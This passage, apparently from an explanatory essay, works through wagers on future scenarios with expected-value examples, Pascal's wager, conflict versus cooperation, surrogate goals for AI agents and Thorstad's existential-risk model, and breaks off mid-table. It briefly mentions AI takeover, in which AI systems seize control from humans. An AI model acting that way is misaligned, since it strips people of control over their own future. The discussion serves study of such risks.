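# How Assumptions About Good and Bad Long-Run Futures Affect the Choice of Action

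## What it means to wager on a kind of future

People who want to influence the long-run future have to decide which possible futures to plan for, because work that helps in one may be useless in another. Wagering on a hypothesis about the future means acting as if it is true because the choice of action matters more if it is. A person can make this wager without thinking the hypothesis is likely.

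Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. The first would build food reserves and seed stores to carry survivors through a war between the great powers. The second would draft inspection rules for an arms treaty. The reserves would be useful only if the powers fight, and the inspection rules only if they cooperate. The foundation thinks cooperation is much more likely. It may still do better to fund the reserves if they would do a great deal of good in a war and the treaty's negotiators would manage nearly as well without the foundation's draft.

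Real choices can also be wagers on a kind of future. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on planning for the date at which AI systems do all AI research themselves, gives several examples. Outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if that date falls by the end of 2027 than if it falls in 2035 or 2045, because the students need years to become useful. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if the date is early.

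Many people who face such choices are longtermists. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of the present. Some longtermists work mainly on existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Others work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any before. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists three possible origins of such suffering: the side effects of some large undertaking, deliberate harm by powerful agents, and processes that run without any agent's intervention. A civilisation that survives and spreads may still contain such suffering, so the two groups can disagree about which futures are most important to prevent.

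Both groups commonly reason with credences and expected values. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a hypothesis. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, describe a bet on a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1, or $4.50. Refusing the bet has an expected value of zero, so on the standard theory one should take it.

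### Comparing two actions across several futures

To apply this to the long run, start by sorting the possible futures into hypotheses H1, H2 and so on, which exclude one another and together cover every case. Write P(Hi) for the credence in a given hypothesis and V(a, Hi) for the value of the outcome if one takes action a and that hypothesis is true. The expected value of a is then

$$EV(a) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,V(a,H_i)$$

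Action b has an expected value of the same form, with the same credences. Subtracting it from that of a gives the advantage of a over b:

$$EV(a) - EV(b) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,[V(a,H_i) - V(b,H_i)]$$

If the two actions lead to equally good outcomes in some future, the bracket is zero and that future adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is. A future that is 2% likely can therefore determine the choice even when one that is 95% likely doesn't affect it.

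This example uses invented numbers for the foundation's two projects. H1 is war, with a credence of 0.2, and H2 is cooperation, with a credence of 0.8. Gains are in arbitrary units of good, relative to what would happen if the foundation did nothing.

| | H1: war (0.2) | H2: cooperation (0.8) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X (reserves) | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Project Y (treaty rules) | 0 | 10 | 8 |

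X comes out ahead by 2, so the foundation does what it would do if it were sure of war, even though it thinks war will probably not come.

Which project is better depends on the credence as well as the gains. If p is the credence in war, X is worth 50p and Y is worth 10(1 − p), and the two are equal when p is 1/6. Below that, the foundation should draft treaty rules. More generally, if one project gains x only under H1 and the other gains y only under H2, the first is better whenever p is greater than y/(x + y). If the reserves gained 490 instead of 50, the threshold would fall to 10/500, or 2%, so a 3% chance of war would be enough to favor them.

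We can add a third future, H3, a long stalemate in which both projects gain 30. If we give it a credence of 0.5 and halve the other two, war has 0.1 and cooperation 0.4. X is then worth 20 and Y 19. X is still the better choice, even though its advantage comes from war, which has only one chance in ten. The stalemate doesn't affect the choice between X and Y because both gain the same in it. With these gains, the choice depends only on how the credence in war compares with the credence in cooperation. The stalemate would matter if the foundation could also fund a project that gained 60 in a stalemate and nothing otherwise, since that project would be worth 30 and would beat both.

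Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, made a similar argument about moral theories. He held that whether to act on a theory should depend on both its probability and its "disparity", the gap between the value of the best option according to the theory and the average value of the other options. A theory on which no action is better or worse than any other has no disparity. One can reject it as a basis for action however probable it is, since it gives no reason to do one thing over another. One can disregard a future in which every available action turns out equally well for the same reason.

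One of the example's two questionable simplifications is that each project is worth zero outside the future it was meant for. Few projects are that useless. Forethought points out that work aimed at an early date for automated AI research also builds a community of researchers, who could turn to other problems if the date turns out to be late. Replacing a zero with a small value can remove the reason for a wager. If the treaty rules also gained 10 in a war (as a basis for the peace, say), Y would be worth 10 and the two projects would tie.

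The other assumption is that the foundation's choice does not change the credences. That seems wrong for much long-run work, whose purpose is to make war or extinction less likely. The usual fix is to make the hypotheses describe only conditions the actor cannot affect, such as how hard a technical problem is or how hostile governments already are, and to count survival or extinction as part of the outcome.

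### Stakes and leverage

A gain of 50 can come about in quite different ways. The stakes of a future are how much value or disvalue it contains that someone could gain or lose. Leverage is how much of what is at stake a present action can change. If S is the stakes in a given future and L the share of them that an action secures, the difference between two actions in that future is

$$V(a,H_i) - V(b,H_i) = S_i\,[L_i(a) - L_i(b)]$$

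The food reserves might secure 10% of stakes of 500, or 1% of stakes of 5,000. Both come to 50, but someone who doubted the stakes would look for evidence about how many people could live, and how well, after a recovery from war, while someone who doubted the leverage would look for evidence about grain and seeds. Even enormous stakes matter to a choice only if some present action would change how things go, so people who argue for a wager from the size of the future also need to show that such an action exists.

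Forethought's note contains an example of the split, though it uses "leverage" to mean the whole impact of an action in a given scenario, including the stakes. The example is reducing the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. The value of doing so is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Forethought estimates that this future is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is automated around 2035 than if it is automated by the end of 2027, largely because early automation carries a greater danger that a few people will end up with most of the power. At 50%, someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to reduce it by more than one and a half points in the 2027 scenario to have a larger impact there. Probability is a separate factor. Someone who thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027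 would need a reduction of more than three points in the 2027 scenario for the expected impact to be larger there.

The estimates are rough, as Forethought acknowledges, but they show how easily an argument can go wrong by considering only one factor. People who favour planning for an early date often point out that the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. Those points affect how much risk one can remove, but they leave out how much the future would be worth if it were saved.

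### The form of Pascal's wager

The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that one should wager on the existence of God because belief was the best bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes his reasons for belief as prudential, where earlier writers had offered evidential ones.

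Pascal's notes contain several versions of the argument. In the simplest, if God exists, a person who wagers for God gains everything and a person who wagers against God ends in misery. If God does not exist, both are left with life as it was. Because the second hypothesis gives the same outcome for either choice, it does not affect the decision, just as the stalemate did not. Any credence in God above zero is therefore enough to favor wagering for God.

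Pascal saw this weakness and had an imaginary opponent object that he might be wagering too much. A religious life requires sacrifices, and if God does not exist, one has made them for nothing. Once the table includes these sacrifices, the hypothesis that God does not exist affects the choice, and so does the size of the prize. Pascal took the prize to be infinite. An infinite gain multiplied by any positive credence is still infinite, while whatever one gives up is finite. In terms of the threshold y/(x + y), he let x grow without limit, so the credence needed shrank towards zero.

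Wagers about the long-run future generalise this. They allow any number of hypotheses, and betting on any of them can bring a gain. These gains are ordinarily finite, so the credence matters again, and each wager fails if the credence is below some threshold. That threshold can still be very low. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal did not need an infinite reward, because he had a finite number of potential readers. Among those who give God's existence some positive credence, one credence is the lowest, and a large enough finite reward would move even a reader who holds it.

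Finite gains also avoid a problem in Pascal's version. Half of an infinite reward is infinite, so by Pascal's arithmetic, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is as good as wagering for God outright. So is a plan to wager for God only if one's ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. Hájek concludes that Pascal's argument is invalid as it stands, since even someone who accepts all its premises need not wager for God outright. With the foundation's finite gains, tossing a coin between X and Y has an expected gain of 9, which is worse than choosing X.

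### Large, bad and tractable worlds

*An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering* (Baumann, 2020) collects hypotheses that, if true, would make present work unusually important, and sorts them into three types: that the world is large, that it is bad, and that it is tractable.

A large world contains, or will contain, a great many sentient beings. One of Baumann's examples concerns how fast a civilisation could settle space. If it expands at a fraction f of the speed of light, the radius of the region it can reach is proportional to f, so the volume is proportional to f³. At half the speed of light, it reaches an eighth of the volume it would reach at nearly full speed. Suppose these are the only two possibilities, the stakes are proportional to volume, and leverage is the same in both. Then a credence of only one in nine in the higher speed gives the two hypotheses equal weight,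 since 1/9 × 1 = 8/9 × 1/8.

A bad world is one that will contain a great deal of suffering unless someone prevents it. For example, one might wager that powerful actors will come into serious conflict and threaten each other with terrible harm, and that some will carry out their threats. In a tractable world, people alive now can do a lot to influence the long-run future. One of Baumann's examples is the hypothesis that civilisation will settle fairly soon into a lasting state. Present values and institutions may then persist, whereas otherwise countless later agents with drifting values will dilute whatever anyone achieves today.

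In the formula, large and bad worlds have high stakes, and tractable worlds offer high leverage. The same condition can raise the stakes and lower the leverage. A future of conflict, for example, may contain more suffering to prevent but leave less room for the compromises through which a small group could prevent it. Baumann notes that some of his bad-world and tractable-world wagers directly contradict each other.

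He writes from a view focused on reducing suffering, and the category of bad worlds depends on that view. If the future will be good anyway, someone with this view has little left to do, so it makes sense to plan for the futures that go badly. Someone who mainly wants humanity to have a long and flourishing future will see large stakes in good futures too, because there is a great deal to lose in them and perhaps more to add. Such a person might instead wager that the present is a time of perils, meaning that existential risk is high now and will fall very low if humanity gets through the coming period. If the risk of extinction were already close to zero, reducing it would achieve little. Or the same person might wager that making AI systems do what people intend is too hard for others to solve without help, but not hopeless. The large-world and tractable-world types need less change to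 fit other views, since more beings and more influence raise the stakes on most views that give weight to the long run.

Baumann favours moderate shifts in priorities rather than taking these wagers at face value, partly because some wagers point in opposite directions and partly because a claim to extraordinary influence may deserve a lower prior probability (a "leverage penalty"). To the extent that someone accepts a wager, he thinks they should act as if the hypothesis is true without assuming that it is.

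Arithmetic supports the second half of that rule. Suppose the foundation discovers Project Z, a network of grain stores run jointly by the rival powers, which would gain 40 in a war and 8 under cooperation. If the foundation had convinced itself that war was certain, it would still choose X, because 50 is more than 40. But if its credence in war is still 0.2, Z is worth 8 + 6.4, or 14.4, against 10 for X. "Act as if war is coming" was a fair summary of the choice between X and Y, but it is bad advice once Z is available, and the foundation can tell this only if it has kept track of its real credences.

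### Forecasts, hopes and precautions

In *Belief, Faith, and Hope*, Jackson (2020) defines accepting a proposition as treating it as true in one's practical reasoning, which can be rational even at a low credence if enough depends on it. In one of her examples, a person's brother has been missing for so long that he is very probably dead, but the person still puts up posters and searches because it would be so good to find him alive. In another, a parent keeps small children off a frozen lake although the ice will almost certainly hold.

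Unlike a wager, a forecast states how likely a hypothesis is, and we judge it by the evidence and eventually by the outcome. The foundation that pays for food reserves forecasts an 80% chance of cooperation and a 20% chance of war. If offered a bet at even odds on whether war will come, it should bet against war, and that would be consistent with buying the grain. A century of peace would not show that buying the grain was a mistake, though it might be some evidence that the 20% estimate was too high.

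Pascal wanted more than this, and advised the unbeliever to act like a believer in order to become one, by taking holy water and having masses said. Hájek and Jackson distinguish a "doxastic" wager, which involves believing in God, from an "acceptance" wager, which involves acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment. Baumann's rule permits only acceptance. Whether people can keep to it is a psychological question, and he warns that thinking a lot about a hypothesis may bias their estimate of its probability.

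Hope and precaution also involve acting as if something were true, according to *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (Pettit 2004). Pettit models precaution on the standard advice to people renovating a house, which is to make every other decision as though a bill agreed at 100,000 dollars will be 110,000, whether or not they believe it will. This guards against being caught out by a cost overrun or some worse catastrophe. Hope, in what Pettit calls its substantial sense, consists in acting as if something one desires will happen or has a good chance of happening, which helps one avoid losing heart. Other philosophers dispute this account of hope. *What May I Hope* (Döring 2014), for example, argues that hope is instead an emotion, a felt evaluation of what seems possible.

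On either view, hoping for something involves caring that it comes about, and people take precautions against things they fear. A wager requires neither attitude towards its hypothesis. One can wager on a war one dreads, a lasting settlement one would welcome, or a speed of space travel one has no feelings about. In each case, the reason to wager is the difference one's action would make. The categories can overlap. The parent by the lake is taking a precaution, and the formula would support it too, since keeping the children off the ice does little harm if it holds and may save their lives if it breaks.

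A wager differs from hope and precaution in how it should respond to evidence. Pettit thinks hope and precaution are both valuable partly because they hold steady while the evidence fluctuates. The householder who keeps to the figure of 110,000 dollars does not reconsider the furniture every time the price of timber falls. A wager has to be reconsidered when the evidence changes, because only the credences and the gains justify it. If the foundation came to put the chance of war at one in ten, X would be worth 5 and Y would be worth 9, so the foundation should pay for the treaty rules.

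## Wagers that cooperation or conflict will prevail

The foundation that chose between grain stores and treaty rules had to decide whether to plan for conflict or for cooperation. People who want to reduce suffering in the long-run future face the same choice on a larger scale. Conflict may cause the worst outcomes, which is a reason to plan for it, but people trying to reduce suffering could probably get more done in a cooperative world. They regard a cooperative future as favourable and one in which powerful groups fight or threaten each other as unfavourable.

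### The case for planning for conflict

The argument for planning for conflict begins with a distinction between downside-focused and upside-focused values. Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, calls a view downside-focused if in practice it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. People who think it matters little whether additional happy beings come into existence usually hold such a view. Upside-focused views put most weight on bringing about a large and flourishing civilisation.

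The argument then depends on most of the preventable suffering being in a few terrible futures. Gloor imagines that a tenth of possible futures continue much like the present, with suffering confined to Earth, and that in another tenth a civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering. A "paradise" project would abolish all suffering in the futures that resemble the present. A "prevention" project would lower the chance of the terrible outcome by one percentage point and raise the chance of a future like the present by the same amount. If B is the suffering in a future like the present and A is the suffering in the terrible one, the paradise project prevents 0.1 × B and the prevention project prevents 0.01 × (A − B). Prevention is better whenever A is more than 11 times B, and suffering spread over thousands of star systems could be many times greater than that.

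Conflict could lead to such outcomes in at least three ways, and threats are the most direct. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. She chooses this harm because he objects to it so strongly, so if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the result is very bad by his values.

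Bargaining can also fail when nobody wants it to. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) cites political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to a war, with terms that roughly reflect each side's chance of winning. But real states disagree about those chances and have reasons to bluff. If one side wins outright, it no longer has to bargain. A winner that is indifferent to suffering could then cause a great deal of it without malice.

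That last case shows a weakness in the argument, because indifference does not require a conflict. Gloor lists conflict among the historical causes of large-scale suffering, along with natural selection, economic competition, hatred of outsiders, sadism and indifference. His example of indifference is factory farming, which peaceful and prosperous countries practise. So a future of cooperation could still contain a lot of suffering. Gloor also warns against taking much comfort from the absence of a third world war, because if a few extreme wars account for most deaths in war, decades without one are weak evidence about the risk.

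The argument also depends on how much influence altruists have, and it is weaker on this point. A small group of them may have almost no influence over great powers that are fighting each other, so it would have to do most of its work before a conflict starts. Forethought notes that even research is risky, because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them, and that researchers are therefore reluctant to share their work widely.

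### The case for planning for cooperation

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to build an AI system that would let the winner impose its values everywhere. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems along with the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to remove most of that suffering even if this means losing most wild habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side.

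But the ecologists may care more about species diversity and large animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. The ecologists might consider this result about 60% as good as victory, in which case both sides would get 60 for certain.

Such bargains reflect power, since neither side will accept less than it expects to get by fighting. Tomasik also works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. He uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the settlement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. To describe the possible settlements he assumes the curve

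$$E = 100 - \frac{W^2}{100}$$

where E is the value to the ecologists and W the value to the welfarists. The welfarists end up with about 34 instead of 20, and the ecologists with about 88 instead of 80.

The same curve can show why effort might achieve more under cooperation. A group with a 1% chance of winning a fight would get 6.12 from the bargain, and a group with a 2% chance would get 8.86. Doubling the group's strength adds 2.74 if the two sides bargain but only 1 if they fight. Only weak groups have this advantage, because once a group's chance of winning exceeds about 23%, a further percentage point is worth less to it in a bargain on this curve than in a fight. The people who most want to reduce suffering in the far future have little power, so they are among the groups that benefit.

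These gains depend on the assumption, built into the shape of the curve, that the stronger side loses very little from its first concessions. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and each values every additional unit of resources equally, then a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources is worth exactly as much to either side as a two-thirds chance of all of them. Tomasik also describes an agent, of a kind he thinks is rare, that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half the available matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter.

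A 2009 post on Econlib raised a more general doubt in response to the economist Robin Hanson's claim that every side can expect to get more of what it wants from compromise than from all-out conflict. It asked whether some parties might have a comparative advantage in conflict, and pointed out that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight. Skill at fighting isn't in itself a reason to refuse a deal, because a stronger side can demand more, as the ecologists did when they got 88. The point about a single willing combatant is harder to answer. A side may fight because it overestimates its strength or regards what it wants as sacred, and Tomasik notes that offering people money for a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise.

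Ordinary politics also gives some reason for caution about assuming that cooperation will prevail. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control debate redirect offsetting amounts of their spending to a cause both support. The balance between them would stay the same, and the shared cause would receive more money. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged this, although he points to plenty of compromise in legislation, diplomacy and business.

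### Weighing the two wagers

These are two of the opposed wagers on Baumann's list. Someone who is unsure whether compromise will generally work or generally fail can give both possibilities some weight when comparing projects, even though they can't both come true.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose we think conflict is 40% likely and would bring 100 units of suffering, while cooperation is 60% likely and would bring 10. Project A develops ways for military commanders to back down from threats, which helps only if conflict prevails. Project B drafts welfare standards that cooperating governments could adopt, and a few of these standards might survive a conflict.

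| | Share of suffering removed under conflict | Share removed under cooperation | Expected units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Project B | 0.2% | 8% | 0.56 |

Project A reduces expected suffering by 0.4 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.40 units. Project B reduces it by 0.6 × 10 × 0.08 = 0.48 units under cooperation and 0.4 × 100 × 0.002 = 0.08 units under conflict, for a total of 0.56. B is therefore the better choice, even though conflict accounts for 40 of the 46 units of expected suffering. Conflict would involve ten times as much suffering as cooperation, but cooperation is more likely, and the share of suffering that B removes under cooperation (8%) is eight times the share that A removes under conflict (1%).

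The result is fairly fragile. A would be better if B removed less than about 5.3% of the suffering under cooperation, if the credence in conflict rose above 0.5, or if conflict would bring more than 150 units of suffering instead of 100. Someone who favours B therefore has to defend the estimate that B would remove 8%, and it is easy to overestimate what a welfare standard will do.

Neither project changes the chance of conflict. A peacemaking project that moved one percentage point of probability from conflict to cooperation would prevent 0.01 × 90, or 0.9 units, more than either project. A shift of only about 0.62 of a percentage point would match B. Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers, and ranks promoting compromise among the most important projects for people who want to reduce suffering.

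### Surrogate goals

If much of the suffering under conflict would come from agents carrying out threats, making those threats harmless would help. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that other agents will threaten that goal instead of the things that matter. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post.

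Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes Alice, who is afraid of death threats. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob, who wants her money, now threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out his threat, the sphere is made but she is still alive. She may well pay him, since she now finds the sphere horrifying, so the method does not stop extortion or keep resources out of the hands of extortionists. Baumann thinks it suits advanced AI systems better than people, who can't easily choose what to care about.

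To work, a surrogate goal should not distract the agent when nobody is making threats, so Baumann chose something that almost never occurs. A threatener should not be able to attack it and the original goal with one act, as Bob could if Alice's new goal were to prevent murder. It should also be about as attractive a target as the original. Alice will face more extortion if it is more attractive, but if it is less attractive, Bob may threaten her life after all or punish her for trying to change her goals.

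Above all, Bob has to believe that Alice really cares about the sphere. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people learn what others value mainly by watching what they do. An agent would therefore have to waste resources on its surrogate goal to give evidence of caring about it. AI systems whose goals other parties could inspect might avoid this problem. Baumann also notes that Alice may not know how much of a burden each threat would be for Bob. She can make the surrogate goal an easier target to be safe, but this weakens her bargaining position.

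In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to agents built on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much of the company's own money as spreading the rumours would cost. They wanted the model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the threat of rumours.

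Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. So did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was about to burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, this method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

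These results show that a language model can treat two threats alike, at least when it only has to choose between giving in and refusing. The models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) were old. A larger limitation is that Oesterheld and colleagues tested only the target of the threats, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that goal instead. The threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless goal if the agent cares equally about both, so the researchers suggest that an agent might also become slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats.

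Surrogate goals split the wager on conflict into several smaller wagers. If they will work and everyone will adopt them anyway, there is little left to do about threats, and effort should go to other kinds of suffering. If they would work but developers might ignore them or build them badly, effort should go to getting developers to adopt them properly. If they don't work, people who worry about threats need another remedy.

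To extend the example, we assume that 70 of the 100 units of suffering under conflict come from threats and 30 from other causes. If surrogate goals work but nobody would otherwise adopt them, a campaign to get them adopted has a 2% chance of succeeding and removing all 70 units. Work on other remedies removes 1% of the suffering from threats wherever surrogate goals are not already preventing it. Work on the other causes removes 1% of those 30 units in every case. The columns give two sets of credences, conditional on conflict.

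| | Adopted anyway 0.3; need a campaign 0.3; don't work 0.4 | Adopted anyway 0.8; need a campaign 0.1; don't work 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption campaign | 0.168 | 0.056 |
| Other remedies for threats | 0.196 | 0.056 |
| Other causes of suffering | 0.120 | 0.120 |

With the first set of credences, both kinds of work on threats are better than work on the other causes, but with the second they are worth less than half as much. Someone who is confident that surrogate goals will succeed without help therefore has a reason to work on other causes instead, even if they think threats are the worst thing about conflict.

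### What agreement could achieve

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask a different question, which is how humanity could reach a future that achieves most of the value that is possible. They think only a narrow range of futures would qualify. They doubt that most people will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, but are more hopeful that a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, will do so and then trade with everyone else.

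Their optimism comes from differences in what people value. Most people might want a pleasant, roughly familiar world, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could then have the Milky Way and the small group all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Some trades would not require dividing resources. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could together create beings who are both blissful and wise. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds well, provided that this required little sacrifice from the majority.

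Forethought attaches several conditions to this hope. The parties need reliable contracts and easy ways to negotiate, and very advanced AI might provide both. Their values must also be compatible enough for a shared solution to exist. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Groups that all want as many resources as possible for different, very specific uses are also unlikely to gain from negotiating. Power must not be too concentrated, because a small group of rulers may include nobody with the right values. The rules for collective decisions must also prevent a majority from banning something a minority values highly when the majority cares little about it.

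Forethought worries most about threats. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out the worst possible threats and the rest go to good things. If good and bad things weigh equally, the future has a value of 99 − 1, or 98% of what was possible. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the value is 99 − 100, which is worse than nothing. Forethought is not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent such threats and still be acceptable to all sides. Existing laws forbid many kinds of extortion but don't rule out every threat that would destroy value.

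This concession makes the line between cooperation and conflict less clear. Threats are a form of bargaining, and technology that makes promises binding could make threats binding too. A peaceful world of reliable contracts might therefore contain some of the suffering associated with war. In the worked example, this would raise the figure under cooperation above 10 units and, if welfare standards did nothing about threats, lower the share that Project B removes below 8%.

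Gloor's distinction between upside-focused and downside-focused views helps explain why people draw such different lessons. In one possible future, 99% of an enormous population is very well off and 1% suffers greatly. Most upside-focused people would consider this close to the best outcome, while strongly downside-focused people would consider it worse than the present continuing indefinitely. Bargaining could plausibly lead to such a future. Gloor recommends dealing with the suffering in targeted ways that leave the happiness intact, because nearly every value system could support that.

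Moorhouse and MacAskill offer another wager, concluding that people should act much more on the assumption that those with different starting points would broadly come to agree about what is good. If they would never agree, it might seem best to seek as much personal power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold over a lifetime. By that person's values, this raises the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of its possible value, a gain of about a millionth. If people would broadly agree, the future is already worth much more. Suppose humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving and would achieve 10% of the possible value if it did. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand would also add about a millionth, and Moorhouse and MacAskill believe a life's work could do better than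 that.

This is a wager on a favourable future. Someone who thought convergence ten times less likely than permanent disagreement would need to achieve ten times as much under convergence for the wager to hold.

### When expecting cooperation makes it more likely

Whether cooperation prevails depends partly on what each side expects of the other, whereas in most wagers the hypothesis is true or false whatever one does. The standard model is the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

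Suppose two rival powers must each decide whether to race to build a dangerous weapon or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. A power that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a power that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3, so restraint is better only if p is more than 3/4. Both powers would prefer joint restraint, but if each thinks the other has a 70% chance of holding back, both will race.

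The American philosopher William James described a similar case in "The Will to Believe" (1896). A few robbers can loot a whole train of reasonably brave passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger fears that nobody will back him up if he resists. If each passenger believed that the others would resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. James concluded that faith in a fact can sometimes help create it, and that in such cases it is absurd to forbid people to believe before they have the evidence.

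The rival powers could use James's point, but one power's private belief that the other will hold back does not make that more likely. Its choice depends on how likely the other is to hold back after seeing what it does. A power might put this chance at 60% if it says nothing and 80% if it publicly stops work and admits inspectors. Restraint is then worth 2.4 without the announcement and 3.2 with it, which beats racing. The power can work this out without believing anything beyond its evidence. James's argument supports believing more than that only where the other side responds to sincere conviction and can tell when someone is faking it.

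Reducing the harm from misplaced trust is often easier than increasing trust. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret weapons programme early enough for the power that held back to catch up and get 2 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p + 2(1 − p), which is more than the 3 from racing whenever p is above 1/2. Two powers that are each 70% confident that the other will hold back would both have raced without inspections, but can now both hold back.

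None of this works if the other side would rather win the race than have both sides hold back. If racing against a power that holds back is worth 5, and the other values stay the same, each side does better by racing, whether the other holds back (5 rather than 4) or races (3 rather than 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the other side learns from a public show of trust only that it can safely take advantage. Tomasik thinks a race to build the first AI system with general abilities is a one-off dilemma of this kind, although its earlier stages give the parties many chances to respond to each other.

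Those repeated encounters can make cooperation reasonable again. If one betrayal would end cooperation for good, a power that betrays the other gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Betrayal then brings no net gain on average, as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Tomasik advises people who want to reduce suffering to offer cooperation first and temporarily withdraw it from those who don't return it. He also warns against settling too early for too little, since a movement that expects to grow may get better terms later.

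Expecting conflict can be self-fulfilling as well. A rival that sees preparations for war may conclude that its own restraint would not be returned. Project A was worth 0.40 units because it helped if conflict came. If the rival took the project as a sign of hostile intent, and this raised the probability of conflict by even half a percentage point, the project would do more harm than good.

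## Wagers that a dangerous period will end

Two powers that survive one arms race may soon face another that is just as dangerous. If so, surviving the first gives them only a little more time. If the danger passes for good, surviving it could secure a very long future. Many people who try to reduce existential risk are in effect betting that the danger will pass. They regard futures in which it passes as favourable because they think a long human future would be good.

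### Why high risk can make survival worth less

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that such high estimates usually make reducing the risk less important, rather than more. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, humanity probably has a short future, so preventing a catastrophe now would save less.

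Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The value of the action is therefore

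$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The benefit of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion therefore doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, and survival is worth five centuries of expected value, counting the present one. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries of value, so the gain is half of v in both cases. Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than v.

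It may be easier to remove one percentage point from a large risk than from a small one, so perhaps we should compare equal reductions in percentage points. This comparison is less favourable to the pessimist, because a one-point reduction is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%.

Future centuries might also be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them or because their lives will be better. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the nth century is worth n times v, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth n² times v. The value of the action is then fv/r with linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth. For a 10% cut in this century's risk, the results are:

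| Growth in value | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
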